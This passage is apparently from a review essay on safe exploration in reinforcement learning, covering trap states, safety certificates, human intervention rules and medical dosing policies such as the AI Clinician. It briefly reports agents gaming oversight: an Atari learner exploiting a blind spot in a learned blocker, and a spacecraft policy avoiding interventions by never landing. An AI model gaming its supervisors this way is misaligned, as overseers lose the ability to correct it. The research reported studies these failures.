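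A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the learner with the best policy starting from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in "Hell" then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticised the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, which they call ergodicity. It does not hold for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again to continue its training. Researchers nonetheless tend to present the assumption as a harmless technicality.

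They therefore required the policy to keep the learner able to return. The designer specifies how likely each possible world is, and the learner may use only policies that would let it get home with at least a chosen probability whenever the operator recalled it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can compute efficiently.

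The learner must also be able to find the way home. Suppose a robot can enter a room with two exits. One leads home and the other into a pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A safe way back exists in both possible worlds, but entering the room is still dangerous because the robot may choose the wrong exit. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy with a high enough chance of success, averaged over all the possible worlds.

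Planning with an average of the possible worlds can also mislead. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model it opens half the time, so a robot that kept trying would be certain to get through eventually. In reality, it would have a 50 percent chance of being stuck for good.

### The cost of ruling nothing out

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that should eventually do well in any environment a computer could simulate. Their standard, asymptotic optimality, is weaker than a regret bound because it requires only that the agent's performance approach the best possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it. They proved that pursuing even this standard leads to disaster in dangerous environments.

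Suppose an agent has tried some behaviour a thousand times with poor results and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that is identical up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the thousand-and-first attempt. The agent's past observations cannot rule this out. To be optimal there too, it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further failure. The agent must therefore try every behaviour infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. (The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found them could stop exploring.)

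Some of those behaviours may be fatal. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability ε = 0.001 of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is 0.7 percent, and this chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The only alternative is for the agent to lose every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose those opportunities only by losing much of its ability to act.

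An agent can avoid this outcome by accepting that it may never find the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn a reward of 0.5 at every step or try a second action, which gives nothing at first but might later start to give 1. The agent initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the second action will never give a reward. After one failure at step 100, it puts the chance that the action will ever do so at 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worth at most 0.455 per step, so the agent stops exploring. Whether it is wise to stop depends on how reasonable its initial beliefs were.

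### What the guarantees assume

The methods in earlier sections avoid these impossibility results because they rule out most possible worlds in advance. They do so in different ways.

| Method | Safe starting point | Other knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Dann and colleagues (ORLC) | None | The full list of states, with a fresh start for each episode |
| Thomas and colleagues | A baseline policy with records | The probability of each recorded action |
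| *Conformal Policy Control* | A policy that keeps harm within the limit | The greatest possible harm |
| Murali and colleagues | A set of safe states | Where each action leads, and how fast safety and reward can change between states |
| Wendl and colleagues (SOOPER) | A fallback policy that is safe in every plausible world | How fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a limit on how complex the dynamics are |

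Methods that guarantee safety need a safe starting point. Murali and colleagues explain that without one, the learner could not certify any state as safe at the beginning, so nothing would constrain its first action. ORLC does not need a safe starting point because it guarantees only a warning about a bad policy.

All five methods also assume that the environment stays the same and that the reward and any cost measure what the user cares about. Several require a model class that contains the true model. SOOPER's proof, for example, assumes that the real dynamics belong to a chosen family of functions.

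*Conformal Policy Control* still needs the safe policy, but not the right model class or carefully tuned settings. According to the paper, machine learning may offer the greatest benefit in important settings that people understand poorly. Designers are also least able to supply the knowledge in the table in those settings.

### When the constants are guesses

The smoothness and complexity constants are among the most fragile items on this list. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, investigated how they are chosen in practice for SafeOpt, the algorithm that tests controller settings while trying to avoid unsafe ones. SafeOpt models the unknown performance function and computes an interval for each setting:

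predicted value ± β · σ

where σ is the model's uncertainty. For the interval to be valid, β has to be at least B, an upper limit on the function's norm. The norm measures complexity, and functions with sharper bumps generally have larger norms. If B is 10, β must therefore exceed 10. Yet every implementation known to the researchers replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee.

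To test whether this mattered, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each. When they used the formula for β, they set the permitted failure probability to 1 percent.

| Choice of constant | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Norm guessed as 2.5 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
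| True norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Norm guessed as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, but with the norm guessed as 2.5, the failure rate on the worst function was 13 times the permitted 1 percent. A user who looked only at averages would miss this, because the average failure rate was just within the limit. Guessing high is safe, but a guess of twice the true norm prevented more than two thirds of the runs from starting.

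Could an engineer work out the norm instead of guessing? Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that there is currently no way to derive a reliable limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. The 2024 paper therefore proposed LoSBO, which certifies a setting if

measured value − E − L · distance ≥ h

This is nearly the rule that the Mars rover used. E is the largest possible measurement error, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the limit on how fast the value can change. If E and L are correct, no unsafe setting can pass. In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations and on average got 91 percent of the way from the safety limit to the best possible value, compared with 82 percent for SafeOpt with the true norm. But the researchers calculated L from the true function, which no real user would know, and added 10 percent.

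A small invented example shows what happens when L is too low. A patient's platelet count must stay at or above 100, and it is 180 on 100 mg of a drug. Each additional milligram lowers it by 2, but the designer has set L to 1. Measurements are exact, so E is zero. For a dose of 175 mg, the rule gives

180 − 1 × 75 = 105

and certifies the dose as safe. The true count at that dose is 180 − 2 × 75 = 30. With the correct constant, the rule would have certified 125 mg but not 150. Halving the constant doubles the distance over which the rule certifies doses, so at the edge of the certified range the count can be as far below the limit as it now is above it. The failure probability δ doesn't cover this error, because the measurements were perfect.

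Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replied that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm, and they estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sets its limit for the norm near the highest of their norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the limit was too low only twice. The algorithm also improved a controller that balances a real pendulum over 30 trials, and every trial was safe.

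However, the proof assumes that the norms of the real function and the random ones come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this also requires prior knowledge. Instead of guessing a number, the user has to trust that the random functions resemble the real one. The 200 test functions were random combinations of the same basic kind, so they provide little evidence of how well real systems fit this assumption.

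Any such constant is also difficult to estimate during learning, because the data come from settings that are already safe and the function may be much steeper elsewhere. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose error is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.9999, an initial error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. Measurements taken well below a = 1 would give little hint of how steep the function becomes near a = 1.

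The problem remains open. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review from September 2026, says that safety depends heavily on the model's settings and that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is "not trivial".

### A valid certificate for a harmful policy

A mistake in the reward can be even harder to notice. The two givinostat policies showed that the more harmful policy can have the better certificate, even when the reward function records the toxicity. If a hospital instead scores treatments on blood counts alone, the policy with the highest score could damage the kidneys of 10 percent of patients and still have an optimality certificate close to zero.

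That certificate is valid, and data from more patients would only make the supervisor more confident in the wrong policy. If a smoothness constant is wrong, a measurement may eventually fall below its predicted limit, but no blood count would ever contradict this certificate, because the error is in what the hospital left out.

Small errors in the reward are manageable. If the written reward differs from the right one by at most η at each of H steps, every policy's return changes by at most Hη. Since the optimality gap compares two policies,

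true optimality gap ≤ certificate + 2Hη

With twelve treatment cycles and η = 0.05, the user should add 1.2 to the certificate, which is on a scale from 0 to 12. But this works only if someone can estimate η, which is hardly possible for a harm nobody thought of.

Wendl and colleagues argue that a separate cost budget stops a system from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour, a problem known as reward hacking. A budget for kidney damage would rule out the hospital's policy if the budget were below 10 percent, but one for low platelet counts would not, so the designer still has to know which harms to measure.

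### Where the knowledge can come from

In the two-world example, nothing distinguishes the two routes, but real problems usually offer more information. An orbital photograph might show the crater, or the ground might get steeper along the way. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that a learner needs beliefs that connect different states, so it can learn about a dangerous place before going there.

A simulator can provide a safe starting policy and a model if the designer can bound how far it differs from reality. Wendl and colleagues require the fallback policy to be safe in every world within that bound. For example, if a simulated car stops in 3 metres and the real distance could be up to half a metre longer, the fallback policy has to brake at least 3.5 metres before an obstacle.

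Records of expert practice can also supply a safe starting policy and direct evidence of its safety. If 299 independent patients have followed a protocol without a severe bleed, a hospital can be 95 percent confident that the rate of severe bleeds is below 1 percent. This bound applies only to similar patients and to harms that doctors would have recorded.

Smoothness constants sometimes follow from physics. Fiedler and colleagues defend the Lipschitz constant because it has a plain meaning, the fastest possible rate of change, and because control engineers already work with such limits. They suggest deriving the constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say practitioners must judge in each case whether it is reliable. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes the first use of LoSBO on a real-world safety-critical problem.

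A stated constant can also be proved wrong. In the platelet example, a cautious doctor would try 125 mg before 175. The count would fall from 180 to 130, a drop of 50 over 25 mg, while a constant of 1 allows a drop of only 25. Even if each measurement could be off by 5, the observed drop would be at least 40, and the constant would allow at most 35. The doctor would know that the constant was wrong while the patient's count was still above the limit. If the count had fallen by only 20, the result would have been consistent with the constant, but the constant could still be wrong at higher doses.

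## When should the system hand over to a person?

Dann and colleagues designed certificates so that a person could intervene when the next policy was not good enough. In their examples, a medical expert chooses the policy for one patient, and a company lowers its price when it cannot guarantee the quality of its automated customer service. To intervene consistently, the person needs a rule for which certificates are good enough.

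### A rule for intervening

Suppose a doctor would achieve a return of ρ_doctor with the next patient, and involving the doctor costs c in the same units. The cost might cover the doctor's time and the delay for other patients. If the return certificate runs from L to U, a cautious rule is to

hand over if L < ρ_doctor − c

If the doctor's return is 0.60 and the penalty for calling the doctor is 0.05, the threshold is 0.55. A policy whose return is certified to be between 0.56 and 0.70 can run, because it is at least as good as calling the doctor if the certificate is valid. If the certified range is 0.50 to 0.90, the system calls the doctor, although the policy might be better by as much as 0.35. The certificate would show that the doctor is the better choice only if its upper end were below 0.55.

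The doctor's return is also an estimate, based on the records. If that estimate ranges from 0.55 to 0.65, the cautious choice is to use 0.65, so the system hands over more often.

The optimality certificate sometimes makes this estimate unnecessary. A doctor who has the same information as the system cannot do better than the best policy, so calling the doctor gains at most εₖ. If εₖ is no larger than c, the gain cannot exceed the cost of the call. This reasoning fails if the doctor notices something the system does not record, such as how frail the patient looks.

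### Blocking a treatment also blocks the evidence

In the earlier example with two treatments, A's interval was 0.45 to 0.75 after 100 trials, and B's was 0.03 to 0.97 after 10. Suppose the hospital requires a return of at least 0.4. The rule then blocks B every time the optimistic learner selects it, so the doctor gives A instead, and B's interval never narrows.

Each of these decisions follows the rule, but together they can lead to a large loss. If B's true average is 0.80, the hospital loses 0.20 points per patient, or 200 points over 1,000 patients. The optimality certificate for A stays at about 0.37 or more, because B's upper end is 0.97 and A's average is 0.60. The supervisor can therefore see that B might be better but never finds out whether it is. If the new results averaged 0.80, 17 more trials of B would raise its lower end above 0.4.

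The hospital can apply the requirement to the running average instead of to each patient, as conservative exploration does. Each patient on A then adds at least 0.05 to a budget for risky trials. The first trial of B could fall short by 0.37, so eight patients must receive A beforehand. Later trials use less of the budget as B's lower end rises. All 17 trials together use about 2.4 points, which 48 patients on A would supply. The average stays above 0.4, but this level isn't guaranteed for each of the 17 patients who receive B.

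Simulated trials put nobody at risk, but the simulator's possible error widens the interval. If simulated patients average 0.70 on B and the simulator could be wrong by 0.2, the lower end is at most 0.50 and B passes. If the simulator could be wrong by 0.35, B fails no matter how many patients the hospital simulates.

The hospital can also ask for volunteers. Some patients may have good reason to accept an interval from 0.03 to 0.97, for instance because A has already failed them, though their consent does not make B safer. These patients may also differ from others in ways that affect how well B works, so their results may not apply to other patients.

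The same conflict arises in robotics. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with two automatic helpers, one that steered it back to a demonstrated path and one that carried out a pre-programmed plan. A scheduler that learns which controller to use may learn to choose the helpers so often that the arm's own policy gets too little practice. The researchers therefore reserved periods in which the helpers could not take over. These periods grew longer after several successes in a row and shorter when the arm strayed too far from the path. A person could still interrupt at any time.

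On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the arm succeeded in 90 percent of attempts with a human intervention rate of 0.8 percent. A method that relied on a human operator succeeded in 84 percent, with an intervention rate of 54 percent. Much of the reduction in human intervention probably came from the helpers doing what the operator had done. Unassisted practice is also easier to justify when the arm can simply try again after a failure.

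### An adviser who avoids traps

Under the rule above, a person steps in when a certificate is poor. Another line of theory studies systems that decide for themselves when to ask for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers a system that learns in a single run with no resets. At each step, the system either acts itself or delegates to an adviser and observes the adviser's action and its result.

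Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that, in every state, the adviser takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than ε. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre. In the example of the rover and two identical-looking routes, such an adviser might usually stay put, but would sometimes take the route to the plain and never the one to the crater. If ε is 0.1, the rover reaches the plain after fewer than ten delegations on average.

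The general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the adviser behaves in it. It draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it treats the action as safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It updates the probabilities after each step and deletes hypotheses that become very unlikely.

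The planning horizon h is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order h^(1/4), and the average loss per step shrinks like 1/h^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore raises the bound on delegations only about tenfold.

However, the bound on the loss also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is lower than the largest possible loss only when the horizon exceeds 28 million steps for ten hypotheses, or 55 trillion for a hundred.

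### A mentor for unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe a system that tries only to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. It does not use a list of possible worlds. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. If the probability is 99.99 percent at each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is 37 percent.

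The system can ask a mentor what to do. It should avoid catastrophe almost as often as the mentor would, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero. To achieve both, it must apply the mentor's answers to new situations. It can do this under the assumption that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, the right response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

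This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is correct, and learning which one doesn't help the system choose in the others. With L = 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with a probability of only 0.000025 on average. But a system that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no answers for at least 90 percent of the sections, so it has to guess there and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have survived for certain. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, any system that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost sure to cause a catastrophe eventually.

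They avoid this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Their algorithm assigns weights to the policies in this class and asks the mentor at random moments to learn which ones agree with the mentor. This limits the number of mistakes. The algorithm also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Under these conditions, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help approach zero.

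The later paper on irreversible dynamics by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to earning reward. It compares the system with a mentor who starts from the same state, so falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided counts as a large loss. The system asks at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions in T steps, where n is how many numbers describe each situation. The table applies this formula to a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

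| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent |
| 3 | 18 percent |
| 10 | 53 percent |
| 100 | 93 percent |

The bound on the average loss per step falls at the same slow rate. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also requires perfect measurements of how similar two situations are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

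The mentor in these papers does not have to be optimal, but a system that copies a mediocre mentor is only guaranteed to do about as well as that mentor. Kosoy's system can do better than its adviser because it uses the adviser mainly to learn which actions are safe. In all three papers, the person answers every request immediately and behaves consistently.

### The labour of watching

Human supervisors get tired and cost money. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much supervision it takes to prevent every catastrophe while a system learns to play Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the slowed-down games for about four and a half hours and blocked dangerous actions. The system got a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a second program on these decisions, and it took over the blocking for the rest of training.

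The blocking program prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it meant shooting the agent's own defences. In Road Runner, where it meant losing a life on the first level, the program reduced deaths from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames.

An earlier version of the blocking program failed in Road Runner, where a player can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the learner found that it could do this in the top right corner, where the program did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training data, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been.

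A learner that received large penalties but was free to act continued to cause catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, it did so because it kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a particular dangerous action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of supervision as

time per observation × observations per dangerous action × dangerous actions needed

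In Pong, the human supervisor needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of dangerous actions, because the learner at first attempted one every 166 observations and each observation took 0.8 seconds to check. Later it attempted only one in about 100,000 observations. If it had been that cautious from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The safer the learner is, the longer a person must therefore watch it to collect enough examples to train a replacement for the supervisor. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

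They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Drug toxicity is more like losing a point, because the patient has already taken the dose by the time the platelet count falls. A doctor would have to judge the dose before the patient takes it, and a certificate would be available at that point.

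### When people step in

A person watching a system may not intervene at the moments that matter most. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, across 24 training runs. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used its estimates of long-run value to judge each action.

The robot's proposed actions were about equally good whether or not people intervened, but its progress had stalled or reversed in the steps before they did. People also did worse when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task from the beginning. Some corrections may have conflicted with the robot's approach, for example when a person grasped an object from the left but the robot had learned to grasp it from the right.

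A study of eight people and a harmless simulated robot is limited evidence about hospitals. But if doctors behave similarly, they would intervene late when a single bad action does the damage, because nothing stalls beforehand to prompt them. The rule for handing over should also reflect this finding: if the doctor takes over halfway through a treatment, ρ_doctor should be the return the doctor can still achieve from that point, which may be much lower than for a patient the doctor has treated from the start.

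Some corrections can also be more useful than others as training data. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that people corrected some parts of a robot's movement consistently and others in varying ways. Its method keeps the robot close to the human correction only where people are consistent. The method had the highest success rate on all four test tasks, but people still intervened at rates of 12 to 65 percent on the three tasks with real robots.

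A system can have a low intervention rate without doing its task well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. A policy rewarded only for avoiding interventions learned to stay in the air. The paper's method keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that had already learned something about landing, and the new policy completed the task.

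### Learning when to intervene

An intervention rule can also come from records of past runs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, developed a method for language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by calling software tools. The method searches for combinations of simple warning signs, such as a failed tool call that repeats an earlier action. At each step, the combination is either present or absent, and the method updates a running score:

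new score = old score × e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

X is 1 if the warning is present and 0 otherwise. The number p is a limit on how often the warning appears in runs that need no help, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. The score starts at 1, and the system intervenes once it reaches 1/α.

Suppose p is 0.2, e^λ is 4 and α is 0.1. Each warning multiplies the score by 2.5, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.625. Three warnings in a row raise the score from 1 to 15.6, above the threshold of 10. If a run needs no help and the chance of a warning is 20 percent at every step, the score's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent.

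In practice, the method has to learn both the warning signs and p from data. The researchers prove limits on the probabilities of false alarms and missed failures, assuming that future runs resemble past ones and that replacing one record barely changes the learned rule. They tested the method on a small coding model by stopping runs that looked likely to fail. This cut the text the model processed by 34 percent and raised the share of correct results among the remaining runs from 18.3 to 21.6 percent. The method also stopped 13.6 percent of the runs that needed no intervention.

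These percentages would fit a test of 120 runs in which the method stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes. With only 22 successes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 3 and 35 percent.

The method also requires data on how each past run would have ended without intervention. A hospital that always intervenes at the first warning never learns which patients would have recovered anyway, so the conflict between blocking and learning also affects the data for the intervention rule.

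### Whether people act on the certificate

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The supervisors in the Atari and robot studies watched the system itself and had no certificates to read, and Dann and colleagues considered only a hypothetical user. These studies therefore do not show whether people respond correctly to a stated bound.

A doctor might read B's interval, 0.03 to 0.97, as "about 0.5" and allow B, because 0.5 is above the required 0.4. False alarms could make this worse. At the false-alarm rate in Dann and colleagues' simulation, only about four alarms in ten concern a bad policy. If a doctor has become used to false alarms and ignores half of all alarms, about two patients per ten alarms receive a bad policy, even though every certificate was valid. Too little trust can also lead to worse results. A doctor with a return of 0.60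 who overrules a policy certified at 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the return by at least 0.10.

The hospital can decide what happens when the doctor does nothing. If the proposed policy runs unless someone stops it, a patient with an inattentive doctor receives B. The hospital can instead make A the default and require someone to approve B. This protects patients from inattention, but not from a doctor who approves every request. B may also go untested again unless the hospital sets aside a budget for trying it.

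## How does medicine decide whether a learning system may act?

Dann and colleagues argued that the lack of quality guarantees limits reinforcement learning in settings such as healthcare. The AI Clinician, probably the best-known medical example, is a good test of that argument because its developers estimated its policy's quality in advance and computed a lower confidence limit. Critics soon asked how much evidence supported these numbers.

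### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a dosing policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital.

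The researchers summarised 48 variables for every four-hour period and grouped the results into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. They estimated the transition probabilities from the records and computed the best policy for that model.

They did this 500 times with different groupings of the states and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on held-out records. They computed the limit with importance sampling and the bootstrap, a combination that Thomas and colleagues call only "semi-safe". On a separate set of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, the policy had an estimated return of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients whose actual doses were closest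 to its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

If we ignore discounting, a return of 84.5 means that about 8 percent of patients die, whereas 16.4 percent of these patients actually died in hospital. The conversion is rough, since the same calculation gives 22 percent for the doctors. Such a large improvement would be extraordinary for sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new treatments for it had failed for 10 to 15 years.

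### Twenty-five patients

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had pointed out the main weakness five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Their group included three of the AI Clinician's developers. They trained a similar policy on the same hospital's records and found that, on average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients contributed to the estimate of its return.

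The 25 patients whose records matched the new policy at every step had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because long records rarely match throughout. Even if these patients had been typical, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 27 percentage points on their mortality. A policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched more patients, but still only 167.

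One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving either drug above all the others. The only patients whose records match that policy needed neither drug and were less ill to begin with. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, even though doctors had hardly ever tried it on them.

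Gottesman and colleagues also examined the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so their doses are far from those of almost any policy that usually recommends small ones. The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is the same kind of evidence, so we can learn little from it about whether the policy would save lives.

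Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that giving no drugs also beat the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models. They also objected to the four-hour periods, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one period, and the data then look like those of a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. In their re-creation of the system, the policy left one patient untreated through hours of dangerously low pressure.

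The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), published the same year. They objected that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so one patient's chart proved nothing about the original. That objection is fair, but their defence of the evaluation is less convincing. In simulations of the doctors' policy, their model predicted a mortality of 22.47 percent, close to the actual 22.5 percent. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' doses, but not that it can predict what would happen under other doses.

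Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in more than two thirds of the states, over 5 percent of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. The policy therefore avoids completely untried treatments, but if doctors choose the recommended action 5 percent of the time, only one record in 8,000 will match the policy for three steps in a row. They acknowledged that their confidence interval might be biased, and called the system "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly.

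### Has the evidence improved?

Matching records are still scarce. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the records of 500 patients were equivalent to only 2.46 records from the policy under test, even though that policy had been fitted to doctors' decisions. In an earlier sepsis study cited by the paper, 2,531 records were equivalent to 3.33.

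A large database can also produce a convincing benefit that isn't there. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for choosing blood-thinning drugs on 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. With a standard reward, the estimated advantage over doctors was 0.0069, with a p-value of 0.048. Adding a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours raised it to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. But both rewards depended on the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a second model to predict disability from information that did not include the treatment, and replaced the main part of the reward with

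−(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

A patient now earned a high reward only by doing better than expected. After a similar correction to the rest of the reward, the advantage fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The correction can also remove part of a real benefit, about a quarter by Rhee's estimate, but if the full 0.0101 had been real, about 0.0075 would have remained. A standard test for unrecorded causes had given the 0.0101 figure a very reassuring score, because the test looks for missing variables and the problem was in the reward.

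The most prominent recent study concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when the first is not enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to start it from 3,608 patients in California. They fixed the rule after training and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals, without using it to treat anyone. The rule would have recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 27 percent).

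The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care clinicians, praises the careful statistics but lists several weaknesses. An unrecorded factor that raised the odds of both treatment and outcome by 46 percent could explain the result. The reward gave one point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death, so a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44. When the researchers gave equal weight to all the reward's components other than death, the rule no longer had a higher estimated reward than the doctors. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because randomised trials of similar drugs together suggest a reduction in deaths of about 5 percent and are compatible with no reduction, although better timing might have a larger effect than the drugs had in those trials.

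An ordinary randomised trial can answer part of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho are alternating between two fixed rules for starting vasopressin. Both rules wait until the patient's dose of other vasopressors reaches a threshold, which is four times as high in one rule as in the other. The trial will show whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, but it does not test the learned rule.

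### How doctors respond to the advice

The AI Clinician's developers went on to test it with doctors. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* entry, with an ethics opinion from January 2022, describes a plan to run the system in two hospital trusts in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty do not see its recommendations. A later stage would display them. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a further study of 64 doctors and patients. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors in the study say whether they would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if the system gave its dose automatically.

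Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for simulated patients on a computer screen. When doctors saw the AI Clinician's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw no advice. Adding an explanation of which measurements mattered most made no further difference. The doctors were still reluctant to adopt such a system, and rated their likelihood of using one between 2 and 3 out of 5. The screen showed no confidence bounds, so the experiment did not test whether a certificate would have changed their decisions.

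In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a member of the research team playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made some of it unsafe by recommending extreme doses. The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting those for which they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe ones.

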